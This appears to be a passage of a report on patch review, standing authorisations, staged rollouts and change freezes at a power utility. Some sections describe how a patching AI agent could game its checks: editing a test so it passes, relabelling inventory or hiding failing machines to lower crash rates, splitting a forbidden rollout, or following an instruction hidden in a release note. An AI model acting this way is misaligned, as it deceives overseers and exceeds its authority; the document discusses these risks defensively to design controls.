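A competent reviewer might not spot such a line, though people who favour human approval often assume one would. Edmundson and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. A patch should be easier to review than an application because it is shorter. But the mruby patch was only a few lines long, and to see what was wrong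 with it, a reviewer would have had to look at the compiler, which the patch didn't touch.

Reviewers also pay less attention when they already have a machine's assessment. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had an aid that announced most of the events needing a response but missed a few. On the events it missed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. The gauges showed the right information to both groups.

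Students in a simulator may behave differently from engineers in a control room, but a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found the same tendency among experts, including pilots. Practice and instructions did not reliably prevent it. A change manager who sees "all 214 tests passed" beside the approve button has a similar aid, and the patches that most need human review are the faulty ones that pass the tests.

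Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user might approve that many. It would be worrying if the 7% they don't approve were no riskier than the rest. An organisation can't find that out from its approval rate, and many have no other measure of how well their reviewers work.

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys software teams. Its 2019 report found that teams were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if their software changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA recommends review by a colleague while the code is being written, backed by automated tests.

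This is the best evidence against change boards, but it has limits. The teams described themselves in a survey, and organisations with fragile systems may adopt heavy approval because their changes keep failing. Most respondents build and run software, and few run substations. The finding is most convincing where the approver knows less about the change than the person proposing it. A grid engineer who approves a controller patch is also outside the software team, but knows things about the substation that the team doesn't.

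Peer review, DORA's alternative, now has to cover far more code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about faults that people notice, but the reversal rate doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has found.

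### Four hundred patches a month

Suppose the utility requires a person to review every patch and 400 arrive each month. At 20 minutes each, that is about 133 hours, or more than 80% of a full-time employee's month. If the change manager has only 20 hours for reviews, each patch gets three minutes. Even the specialists at Team Atlanta ran each of their ten combinations only once because checking the patches by hand took so much effort.

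Whether the 133 hours are well spent depends heavily on who wrote the patches. The table uses invented figures for the reviewer, who catches half of the bad patches and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It uses a bad-patch rate of 1% for vendors, as in the earlier server example, and 20% for agents, which is roughly what Team Atlanta found among patches that had passed their tests.

| | 400 vendor patches | 400 agent-written patches |
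|---|---|---|
| Bad patches | 4 | 80 |
| Bad patches caught | 2 | 40 |
| Good patches wrongly rejected | About 20 | 16 |
| Review time per bad patch caught | 67 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

With vendors' patches, the reviewer delays ten good patches for every bad one caught and will go weeks without seeing a real fault, which makes it very hard to stay alert. With agent-written patches, the same reviewer catches 40 bad ones but lets another 40 through, so a fleet that depended on this review would be at serious risk. The agent's patches need better tests before they reach a reviewer.

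Software can shorten the review queue. AgenticVM, a system built by Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), reduced 3,983 scanner findings to 82 high-priority ones, partly by setting aside everything below 7.0 on the ten-point severity scale. The same method could sort patches for review, although AgenticVM used it on findings. The utility would still have to patch the less severe flaws that its reviewers never see, since attackers can combine them.

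The utility can also measure how well its reviewers catch bad patches. *DeepDiff* (2026), a study of automated patch checking, tested its checker on 496 deliberately wrong patches, made by introducing one to three small errors into developers' correct fixes. The utility could add a few such patches to the review queue each quarter, with a safeguard to keep them off real machines, and count how many the reviewers stop. If it includes only patches that have already passed the automatic checks, the result is a direct estimate of r in the break-even rule. The test would also give reviewers of vendor patches some errors to find.

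### What the tests don't know about the plant

Much less research has addressed the third question, whether a patch suits this fleet. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) comes close, but its system changes security settings on live machines instead of patching code. One AI agent proposes each change, and two others have to approve it. On Linux test machines, the system resolved up to 73% of the problems a security scanner found. Fixed rules prevent it from altering disk partitions and file systems, since a mistake there could leave a machine unable to start.

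The two approving agents judge the change and its likely side effects, but they don't yet consider what software each machine is meant to run. Hamara and colleagues list this as future work. A setting that is safe on a blank Linux server might cut off the one program the server exists to run, and the scanner would still record a success.

Better inventories could supply some of this knowledge, such as that a server hosts the outage map or that a controller's firmware is two versions old. Other facts are known only to staff or change by the hour. Suppose a controller patch passes every laboratory test but interrupts communications for 40 seconds. That is harmless on most days, but today the grid engineer knows that a neighbouring line is down for repair, that the substation is now the hospital's only supply, and that the crew who could operate the breakers by hand are 90 minutes away. The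 engineer is right to postpone the patch, even though the patch itself is good.

Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on such matters and leave the repeatable checks to machines. Anthropic gave similar advice in its response to 1Password's study. It said that verification should rest on running the patched software, not on inspecting the code, and that experts in the field should remain the final reviewers while models are at their current level. The engineer then needs evidence from those runs, because a row of green ticks doesn't show what the tests covered. For a controller patch, the request for approval should include:

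- the cause of the flaw and the place where the patch corrects it, with an explanation if the two are far apart
- proof that the exploit worked before the patch and failed afterwards, along with the variants that the testers tried
- every difference in behaviour that the tests found, including those that the author intended
- the exact hardware and firmware versions tested, and the ones in the fleet that nobody tested
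- how long the equipment will be out of service, and the result of a practised rollback

The exploit has to work on the unpatched machine first. If it fails there too, perhaps because the laboratory is set up differently, its failure after the patch doesn't show that the patch works.

A patch agent's request should also include a record of what the agent did. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose behaviour people can audit. The review points out that success in the final task doesn't show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its permitted scope. For example, an agent could make a test pass by editing the test, and the reviewer would see that only in the record.

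The utility rarely has the source code for a vendor's patch, so it has to ask the vendor for the first few items, and some vendors will refuse. The engineer can still check restarts and rollback by testing the patch on a spare controller of the same model. It would also be sensible to ask the engineer for the state of the substation before showing the test results or any AI recommendation. Otherwise, the engineer might approve the patch because it passed the tests, without considering the hospital.

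## How can people authorise a rollout once and let a machine carry it out?

A grid engineer who spends an afternoon on one controller patch has no time left for monthly laptop updates. Under a standing authorisation, the head of IT decides once which laptop updates may go ahead, and a rule-based deployer applies that decision every month. This works only if the policy is precise enough for simple software to check each patch against it.

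### What the signed policy must state

The utility's laptop policy might contain the following terms, with invented figures.

| Term | What the laptop policy states |
|---|---|
| Machines covered | The 3,000 staff laptops and nothing else |
| Trusted patch sources | Security updates with a valid Microsoft signature; no drivers, new features or code written by an agent |
| Preconditions | The laptop has a recent backup, and a technician has rehearsed the rollback this quarter |
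| Maintenance windows | Installation at any hour; forced restarts only between 7 p.m. and 6 a.m. |
| Health limits | Crashes and failed sign-ins at most one percentage point above the rate on unpatched laptops |
| Pause conditions | A breached limit, or no health report from more than 5% of patched laptops; the duty administrator may also pause at any time |
| Rollback conditions | The tool may roll back up to 30 laptops by itself; beyond that, the duty administrator decides |
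| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the vendor changes how its updates work |
| Named owner | The head of IT, with a named deputy |
| Log | Every file installed, on which machines and when, with the health results and the reason for any pause |

Vague wording does the most harm in the policy's descriptions of machines and sources, because these define the class of changes it permits. The maintenance windows can include a change freeze, with dates on which the policy permits no changes. Ordinary office tools can enforce these windows. *The Return of the Maintenance Window* (Ooms, 2026) describes how Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, now offers them for Windows and driver updates.

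Health limits are harder to write. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change on its way into Meta's production services. At each stage it can compare machines that have the change with similar machines that don't, so a surge of sign-ins on Monday morning raises the numbers in both groups and doesn't look like a fault. People who write a check can also specify what happens when data are missing, which matters for laptops because a crashed one may report nothing.

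False alarms caused Meta a lot of trouble because engineers stopped investigating checks that fired too often, and each false alarm held up the changes queued behind it. Over one year the company cut its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. One method was to replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data to show its owner which real incidents and harmless blips would have stopped a rollout. The utility could replay its own limits against last year's updates before the head of IT signs. KL and colleagues also found that most owners never changed the default checks, and that even a well-tuned check becomes outdated as the service around it changes. An expiry date on the policy helps with both problems because somebody has to review the limits before renewing it.

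*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a scheme for testing changes that AI agents make to themselves, calls for an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. The authority is easy to forget. If an alert goes to an administrator who believes that only the head of IT may halt a rollout, the rollout continues until the administrator reaches the head of IT. The scheme's log includes hashes of the old and new versions. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes whenever the file does. By default, the scheme treats any version altered during the trial as a new candidate. If Microsoft reissues an update after the first 30 laptops have installed it, the new file should therefore start again with 30 laptops.

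### Why the agent must not widen its own authority

Suppose a patch agent reads the vendor's notes, picks an update and asks the deployer to install it. Even if the agent can't edit the policy, it may have other ways to authorise its own changes.

The agent could relabel an outage-map server as a laptop in the inventory, or mark failing machines as retired so that the crash rate drops. It might do this to finish its task as quickly as possible, or because an attacker hid an instruction in a release note. The agent therefore needs to have no write access to anything the policy check reads, including the inventory, the list of sources and the health data.

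*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a security design in which AI agents that manage cloud software can control machines only through a gateway. When an action needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows a person the exact command and a preview of its effects. The approval covers only that command and expires, so the agent can't reuse it for something else. Most actions in development run automatically, but changes to production need approval, and the design doesn't allow deletions in production.

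Those rules are stricter than the utility's laptop policy, which lets the deployer change working machines without a new approval. The utility can still borrow the idea of tying permission to an exact item by having the deployer record the hash of the file that the first laptops received and send only that file to the rest.

An agent could also stay within each limit and still do too much, for example by splitting one forbidden rollout to 3,000 laptops into a hundred permitted ones of 30. The design caps the number of changes per period. It also stops the agent and calls a person after repeated failed repairs of the same item, after repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it.

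The Linux system that Hamara and colleagues built, in which AI agents approve each other's changes, relies more on judgement. Its main agent runs commands directly on the machine it is fixing, with up to three attempts per problem by default. That was reasonable on test machines, but on a working fleet the utility would still need a gateway or something like it, because reviewing a plan doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards.

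### A 40-hour rollout

The deployer could send a monthly update to the laptops in four stages.

| Stage | Laptops patched so far | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 4 hours |
| 10% | 300 | 12 hours |
| 40% | 1,200 | 24 hours |
| The rest | 3,000 | None |

The waits add up to 40 hours. Under a three-day deadline, that leaves 32 hours for the installations and for laptops that are switched off. If the update breaks every machine it is installed on, the helpdesk has 30 laptops to repair instead of 3,000.

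Ideally, the vendor has already tried the update on its own staff and a small group of customers. CISA, the FBI and the Australian Signals Directorate ask software manufacturers to put all code and configuration changes through defined phases. Those changes would include rules like the ones behind the CrowdStrike outage. Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets* lists an internal rollout and a limited first release among the phases.

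A person can intervene between two stages only if the wait is long enough for a fault to appear, an alert to reach someone, that person to decide what to do, and the order to pause to reach the machines. Microsoft warns that a pause in Windows Autopatch can take up to eight hours to apply, because devices check in for new instructions roughly that often. Even an administrator who spotted a fault in the first minute might not be able to keep it from the next 270 laptops. If the pause took the full eight hours, the 12-hour wait would leave four hours to notice the fault and decide.

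The utility can avoid this problem by making each stage wait for a go-ahead, which the deployer gives only after the health checks have passed. A fault or a broken monitoring system then stops the rollout without anyone sending a pause order. The administrator still needs a pause button for laptops in the current stage that haven't installed the update yet.

The time of day matters too. If the first stage starts at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the third starts at 1 a.m. on Wednesday, when the administrator is asleep. Most of the laptops will also have been closed since about 6 p.m., so the 12-hour wait includes only about five hours of use. Moving the third and fourth stages to 8 a.m. brings the total to 47 hours and still leaves 25 hours to spare.

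### How many machines reveal a fault?

If a fault hits each machine with probability p, the chance that at least one of n test machines shows it is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

A fault that affects each machine with probability p will miss all n test machines with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a fault affects 1% of machines, 100 test machines have a 63% chance of revealing it, and 300 have a 95% chance. The 30 laptops in the first stage have only a 26% chance, so that stage mostly protects against faults that break a large share of machines. As a rough rule, a 95% chance of detection requires 3/p machines. For a fault that affects one laptop in a thousand, that is about 3,000 laptops, which is the whole fleet.

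The formula also assumes that someone recognises a single failure as a fault. Suppose the policy pauses the rollout only when at least 2% of patched laptops fail. A fault that affects 1% of laptops would break about three of the first 300, with only about an 8% chance of breaking the six needed to trigger a pause. The deployer would probably carry on despite the failures. A percentage limit therefore works best against widespread faults, and somebody still has to read the individual crash reports. At Meta, the people who write checks can set some of them to be skipped on the smallest groups, which have too few machines to support a conclusion.

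The chance of catching a fault is much lower for substation controllers. If the utility owned 12 of one make, then even patching and watching all 12 would give it only an 11% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of controllers, and there would be no unpatched controllers left to protect. The first stage would also test the patch on a live substation.

Small, varied OT fleets therefore need engineering tests. An engineer with one spare controller can open and close a dummy breaker, cut the communications link mid-command and restart the unit under load. These tests create the conditions in which a fault would show, so testing one controller on a bench can reveal more than observing hundreds of idle ones. Each controller patch needs its own approval because the result applies to that make and firmware version, and someone has to weigh it against the state of the grid that week.

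### When the formula is wrong

The formula assumes that machines fail independently and with equal probability, but real faults often cluster. Suppose 30 of the laptops, again 1% of the fleet, have an unusual modem that field crews use, and an update breaks all 30. If the first 300 laptops all come from head office, the chance of finding the fault is zero, not the 95% the formula gives. Including two of the field crews' laptops in the first stage would almost certainly reveal it. A fault that breaks every machine will appear on the first one updated, whichever it is.

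Two faults in Microsoft's autumn 2026 updates show how a test group can miss a problem. TechSpot's *Microsoft issues emergency Windows 11 patch to fix Remote Desktop and audio* reports that September's emergency fix left crashes on AMD graphics hardware unsolved, so a test group without AMD graphics would not have shown them. KBY Technologies' *Windows Server 2025 Hotpatch KB5138318 Fixes IPv6 Crash* describes a fault in a November hotpatch, an update that takes effect without a restart. The fault could crash only servers with two particular network settings, and only when a timer on a network route ran out, so even a test group of a thousand servers would have missed it if none had those settings.

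A fault may also stay hidden throughout the wait. Another 2026 hotpatch could break "Reset this PC", the Windows tool for reinstalling a faulty machine. Microsoft released it on 10 March, but the change log in its *March 10, 2026—Hotpatch KB5079420 (OS Builds 26200.7979 and 26100.7979)* (2026) did not list the fault until 9 April. Few people reset a working laptop, so a 40-hour rollout would have finished with every health check passing. Having a technician try the reset on one laptop would have helped more than adding laptops.

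### Changes that cannot be undone

A rollback condition is useful only if the rollback works. Microsoft notes that some Windows updates can't be uninstalled. Windows' Known Issue Rollback feature can switch off one faulty part of an update and keep the rest, but Microsoft's *New resource on Known Issue Rollback (KIR) for Windows update management* describes it as built into non-security updates, so the utility shouldn't count on it for a security patch. Removing a security patch also reopens the flaw, so the utility may need a mitigation ready before it starts the rollout.

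An update can damage the tools people would use to recover from it, as in the case of the reset fault. *Microsoft rushes out emergency Windows updates after September patch breaks Remote Desktop* (Huculak, 2026) describes another case, in which the monthly security update broke the program many administrators use to control Windows machines remotely. The health checks should therefore include a remote connection and a practice recovery on at least one patched machine.

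Firmware updates can be harder to reverse than Windows updates. Some devices block older firmware so that an attacker can't reinstall a vulnerable version. Others stop working if the power fails during an update, and an engineer then has to repair or replace them on site.

Database migrations can make a patch hard to undo. Suppose a patch for the outage map merges two fields in its database, the customer's address and the location of the fault. Staff can restore last night's backup, but they would lose every outage customers have reported since. They can't just reinstall the old program, because it would look for fields that no longer exist. A safer patch adds the new field and keeps the old ones up to date. The utility deletes the old fields some weeks later, as a separate change with its own approval.

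A standing authorisation should exclude any change whose rollback nobody has rehearsed. When such a change is unavoidable, approval is most useful just before the irreversible step, after the tests have finished and someone has confirmed that the backup can be restored. The approver should also know what staff will do if the change fails, such as taking outage reports by phone.

### Windows Autopatch and the hotpatch default

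Windows Autopatch already offers much of this mechanism for office machines. Microsoft's *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* (2026) announced that from September, customers could choose automatic or manual approval for each type of update. Microsoft recommends automatic approval for security updates and manual approval for optional ones. Pausing an update stops it from reaching more devices but doesn't remove it from those that already have it.

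Its preset schedule is much slower than the utility's 40 hours. Microsoft lists a test group that receives an update immediately, followed by groups that wait one, five, nine and ten days. This gives slow-developing faults more time to appear, but it misses a three-day deadline. Group sizes also matter. Slides from the MMS MOA conference in 2025 show groups of 1%, 9% and 90% after the test group, so most of the fleet gets the update in the last step.

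In May 2026, Microsoft turned on hotpatching by default for eligible devices. Tulip (2026), in *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default*, says that organisations typically allow three to five days before forcing a restart, and that a normal update doesn't protect a machine until it restarts. Four companies, each with 30,000 to 70,000 devices, told Microsoft that hotpatching had halved the time they took to patch 90% of their machines. Microsoft chose the companies, and the figure measures speed rather than safety. The reduction is still plausible, since hotpatching removes the wait for a restart, which everyone had.

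The restart delay also had the accidental benefit of making a bad update take effect gradually, even within one group, because laptops restarted on different days. A hotpatch takes effect as soon as it is installed. Microsoft doesn't support automatic rollback of hotpatches, and removing one by hand requires a restart. In November, Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Hotpatch KB5132043 Triggers 0xC0000099 App Errors* (2026) reported that a hotpatch could cause application errors and that the temporary workaround also needed a restart. Ordinary updates break things too, as September's did, and these few cases don't show which kind fails more often.

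It is less clear who authorised the new default. Microsoft announced it in March and let customers opt out from 1 April. It also kept their existing deferrals and groups, and Tulip argues that hotpatching delivers the same security fixes. But some administrators who commented on the announcement couldn't tell whether the change applied to them. One had set up update groups by hand, had barely tested hotpatching and didn't think of the organisation as an Autopatch user. Tulip replied that the change would apply unless the organisation blocked it. NHS Digital's alert to health organisations, *Microsoft Releases March 2026 Security Updates* (2026), mentioned the change but was mainly about 83 vulnerabilities, so a busy reader could easily have missed it.

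If the utility's head of IT read the notice and decided to keep the default, the utility authorised the change. If nobody read it, the original permission for security updates still stood, but nobody had agreed to let them take effect immediately and without automatic rollback. The laptop policy therefore expires when the vendor changes how its updates work, even though the head of IT might well sign it again the same day.

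Some updates still require a restart under this default. Microsoft's *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026) announced an exception for the very next month and said the next restart-free update would probably come in August. The utility's policy therefore still needs to include the hours for forced restarts.

### Sending critical machines to a person

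A fleet-wide deployer must also identify which machines the standing authorisation excludes. *Autonomous AI-based Cybersecurity Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (Paulraj, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called AISA that automatically finds and fixes flaws but sends plans for business-critical assets to a human expert.

The worked example involves a controller in a power-grid substation. AISA detects unusual outbound traffic, matches the controller's firmware to a known flaw and immediately cuts the controller off from internet-facing connections. It then rates the flaw 0.97 for impact, because other systems depend on the controller and attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The proposed fix is a firmware upgrade and a restart, which AISA holds until an expert has confirmed that the firmware is compatible and that the work won't interrupt the power supply.

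Routing by asset suits the utility because the danger of a patch depends heavily on the machine. However, the published algorithm requires approval only when the AI has to write a new repair script. If a script for that flaw already exists, the algorithm runs it immediately, even on a critical machine, which contradicts the substation example. A script that an expert approved for one substation could then run at another where conditions are different. The system should check whether the machine is critical before it looks for a script.

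AISA also isolates the controller without waiting for approval. Cutting an internet connection is probably right during an attack, but a rule that also cut the link to the control room would leave operators unable to see or command the substation. A grid engineer can prevent this by listing in advance which connections the system may cut at each site. The list amounts to a standing authorisation for isolation, while each patch still needs its own approval.

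Paulraj and colleagues projected the benefits by applying assumptions, such as a 60% cut in recovery time, to public data on ransomware. They report large gains, including a fall in the time to contain a breach from 280 days to under 15 minutes. These figures do not come from a working grid, so they are weak evidence of how well the routing would perform.

This arrangement depends on services being correctly labelled "critical". The outage map is an ordinary web service on a calm day, but the control room relies on it during a storm. The owner of each service should set its label and the conditions that change it, such as a severe weather warning. An agent may propose raising the label, but only the owner should be able to lower it.

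## What happens when a patching deadline meets a change freeze?

A change freeze bans changes for a set period unless an exception is authorised. This becomes a problem when attackers begin using a flaw during the freeze, or when a government patching deadline falls within it.

In December 2021, an urgent patching deadline fell at a time of year when many retailers and finance departments freeze their systems. Log4j is a logging component used in a huge range of software. On 10 December, its developers released a fix for a flaw that let attackers take over a server by making it log a short piece of text. CISA ordered federal agencies to patch, mitigate or remove affected internet-facing software by 23 December. The first fix and a popular workaround were both incomplete. The developers released three more versions by 28 December, so anyone who had planned a single exception to a freeze needed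 several.

### Do freezes prevent failures?

Organisations freeze changes when an outage would do more harm than usual or when few people are around to repair it. Retailers freeze changes before Christmas and finance departments at year end, and election offices avoid changing voter registration and results systems close to polling day. When California's grid operator expects high demand, it can warn companies not to take equipment offline for routine maintenance. In a plant that runs continuously, a freeze is the normal state. A refinery may go several years between major shutdowns, and many changes have to wait for one.

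The main argument for a freeze is that changes cause outages. Google's engineers wrote in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that roughly 70% of outages came from changes to a live system. But most of the postponed changes still have to happen. Suppose the utility makes 20 changes a day and one in 50 fails. A ten-day freeze avoids about four failures in December, but the 200 postponed changes then cause about four in January. The freeze leaves the number of failures about the same but moves them to a quieter week, which may be well worth doing.

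A change freeze could lead to more failed changes if staff rush the backlog through in large batches afterwards. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority looked at about a million changes that financial firms made in 2019 and found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had a higher success rate than firms with long release cycles. This may be because better-run firms are able to release more often, and the regulator compared release habits, not freezes. There seems to be no good study of similar organisations with and without freezes.

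A freeze can also cause an outage, for example when a security certificate expires because nobody had permission to renew it.

Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) contains a sample policy for a freeze that depends on performance instead of the calendar. A service that has had too many errors over four weeks must stop releasing changes until it recovers, except for security fixes and fixes for the most urgent faults. A calendar freeze can include the same exemption, which is easier to agree on well before the freeze begins.

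### CISA's three-day deadline

The strictest general patching deadlines in the United States come from CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June. It applies to federal civilian agencies but exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It doesn't apply to private companies or state governments, though FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, is introducing matching rules.

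The deadline for each flaw depends on four risk factors:

- The vulnerable machine is publicly exposed.
- The flaw is in the KEV catalogue.
- An attacker can automate every step of exploiting it.
- Exploiting it gives total control of the machine, as opposed to partial control.

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency only has to work out which of its machines are exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations, which reduce to a few rules.

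| Risk factors present | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| KEV listing only | 14 days |
| Exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | The next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

If a flaw with a three-day deadline is in the KEV catalogue and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also carry out forensic triage, a check on whether attackers have already broken in. Patching the flaw doesn't remove them. IANS finds the requirement vague and expects it to mean searching logs for known signs of attack (*Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines*, 2026). IANS also points out that the deadlines run in calendar days, so weekends and holidays count.

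Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". But Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

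CISA was already setting deadlines this short in the autumn. *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published on Tuesday 27 October, described flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, that could let attackers take over a web server without a password. The midterm elections were a week away. States and counties run American elections, so CISA's deadline for federal agencies didn't apply to their websites, but any site running the vulnerable software needed the fix just as urgently.

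CISA tested the scheme on one large agency's flaws before issuing it. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that 1% fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. If other fleets are similar, most flaws can stay unpatched through a ten-day freeze without a missed deadline. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

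Both could be right, because 1% of a very large number is still a lot of deadlines. If flaws that must be patched within three days turn up in the utility's servers twice a month on average, there is about an even chance that at least one will appear during a ten-day freeze. The utility should plan for an exception in every freeze.

### India's 12 hours

*Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation*, issued by India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, on 25 May 2026, sets shorter deadlines. Organisations should act within 12 hours, where feasible, on flaws that attackers are already using against internet-facing and "crown-jewel" systems. They have one day for such flaws on internal systems, unless they have put other protections in place and documented them. Critical flaws have a deadline of one day on exposed systems and three days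 on important internal ones, and other high-severity flaws have a deadline of five days.

CERT-In offers these times as "indicative" guidance and encourages organisations to apply the blueprint according to their own risks. An organisation can meet them by patching, mitigating or removing the exposure. A company in Mumbai that takes a vulnerable server off the internet after 11 hours has done what CERT-In asks, even if the patch waits until the freeze ends. CISA, by contrast, treats installing the patch as the default and tells agencies to contact it if they have severe difficulty.

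CERT-In also calls for "human approval for critical actions" wherever organisations automate security work, but it doesn't specify which role should give that approval. A 12-hour deadline can run overnight, so the approver must be reachable at night.

### Rules for power grids and factories

The NERC CIP standards are mandatory for the owners and operators of North America's bulk power system. The standards' patching rules cover systems that could have a medium or high impact on the grid, which would include some of the utility's substation controllers but not its staff laptops.

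Under CIP-007-6, the utility has to evaluate new security patches at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for mitigating the flaw. A patch released just after one evaluation could therefore wait about 70 days before the utility has to install it or produce a plan, which is easily enough time to accommodate a ten-day freeze.

The standard requires senior approval only when the utility changes its plan. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* (2026), a presentation by the body that oversees compliance in Texas, quotes the rule that the utility must carry out the plan on time unless the "CIP senior manager or delegate" approves a revision or extension. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018) describes further management review as prudent but not compulsory. The original decision needs only a record, and Texas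 RE's *CIP 201* lists a record of installation or a dated plan as examples of evidence.

CIP-010-4 requires the utility to keep a baseline for each system, listing its software, open network ports and installed security patches, and to authorise and document any change that departs from it. Every patch on these systems therefore needs authorisation, but the utility chooses who gives it. The standard's examples of evidence include an electronic authorisation for each change, so a utility that wants a standing authorisation should discuss it with its auditors first. Fortress Information Security's *A Guide for Streamlining CIP-007 and CIP-010 Compliance* adds that staff must check a patch's authenticity before installing it.

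CIP-007-6, which Texas RE was still teaching in February 2026, may soon be replaced. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* asks federal regulators to approve a successor, CIP-007-7.

Energy Central's *NERC CIP needs vulnerability management, not patch management* criticises the 35-day cycle for ignoring risk. A utility has to patch or mitigate a trivial flaw on the same schedule as one that attackers are using, which takes time away from more dangerous problems. The criticism is fair, and the cycle is also too slow for urgent flaws, because 70 days is a very long time to leave open a flaw that CISA wants fixed in three.

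IEC 62443-2-3, a 2015 technical report on patching industrial control systems, is binding only if a contract or regulator adopts it. Its main use here is to distinguish "approved" patches, which have passed the equipment supplier's tests, from "authorized" ones, which the plant's owner has tested and accepted. A supplier's email announcing an approved patch is therefore no reason to lift a freeze.

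The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that make or sell digital products in the EU, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Where applicable, products must install security updates automatically by default, and users must be able to opt out or postpone them. A recital in the law's introductory text excludes products for professional networks from this default, especially in critical and industrial environments where an automatic update could interfere with operations. Their makers must still tell customers about flaws and supply updates without delay. The utility's European counterparts will therefore continue to decide when to update a controller.

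| Rule | Whom it binds | Who must approve | Record or plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 26-04 | US federal civilian agencies | Each agency sets roles in its own policy | Tracking and reporting, plus triage for the worst flaws |
| CERT-In's blueprint | Nobody (guidance for Indian organisations) | A person, for critical actions; no post named | Documentation of other protections, if an internal patch is late |
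| CIP-007-6 | Owners and operators of the North American bulk grid | CIP senior manager or delegate, to revise or extend a plan | Installation record or dated plan |
| CIP-010-4 | The same | Whoever the utility has given the authority | Each change and the updated baseline |
| IEC 62443-2-3 | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator adopts it | The plant's owner; no post named | Inventory and the status of each patch |
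| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers and sellers of digital products in the EU | Nobody; the user can opt out or postpone | The manufacturer's notices to users |

### Day two of a ten-day freeze

Suppose the utility freezes all changes from Monday 21 December to Wednesday 30 December 2026, to protect year-end billing while many staff are away. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday, CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue. It affects the web software on all 40 of the utility's internet-facing servers, and the vendor has a patch ready. Attackers can automate the whole attack and gain total control, so all four risk factors are present. A federal agency would have until Friday, Christmas Day, to fix it. The directive doesn't bind the utility, but CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation, and the utility's board has adopted the deadlines.

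The utility can wait until the freeze ends, make an exception and patch on Wednesday, take the servers offline to mitigate the flaw, or take them offline and then patch. The table uses the earlier invented figures of $1 million for a breach and a 1% chance of a bad patch. A bad patch costs $200,000 in a normal week, and IT managers estimate twice that during the freeze. Attackers are already using the flaw, so the daily chance of compromise is now 5%. Keeping the servers offline costs $20,000 a day, and taking them offline takes two hours.

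| Choice | Expected breach loss | Cost of being offline | Expected loss from a bad patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, and patch on 31 December | $370,000 | None | $2,000 | $372,000 |
| Make an exception, and patch on 23 December | $50,000 | None | $4,000 | $54,000 |
| Go offline, and patch on 31 December | $4,000 | $180,000 | $2,000 | $186,000 |
| Go offline, and patch on 23 December | $4,000 | $20,000 | $4,000 | $28,000 |

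Waiting is by far the worst choice. A bad patch during the freeze would have to cost about $32 million before waiting became cheaper than an exception. The best choice is to go offline at once and patch the next day, unless the servers are badly needed. During a storm, customers use the outage map to report fallen lines, so a day offline might cost more than $46,000. In that case, it would be cheaper to patch the servers while they stay online.

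Disconnecting a system from the internet can change its patching deadline under CISA's rules, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, but it doesn't always give operators more time. If attackers couldn't automate this attack, disconnecting the servers would extend the deadline to 14 days, or 5 January, and the patch could wait until the freeze ends. But if a listed flaw can be exploited automatically and gives attackers total control, the three-day deadline applies even to a disconnected machine. Presumably CISA is worried about an attack that gets in another way and then spreads by itself.

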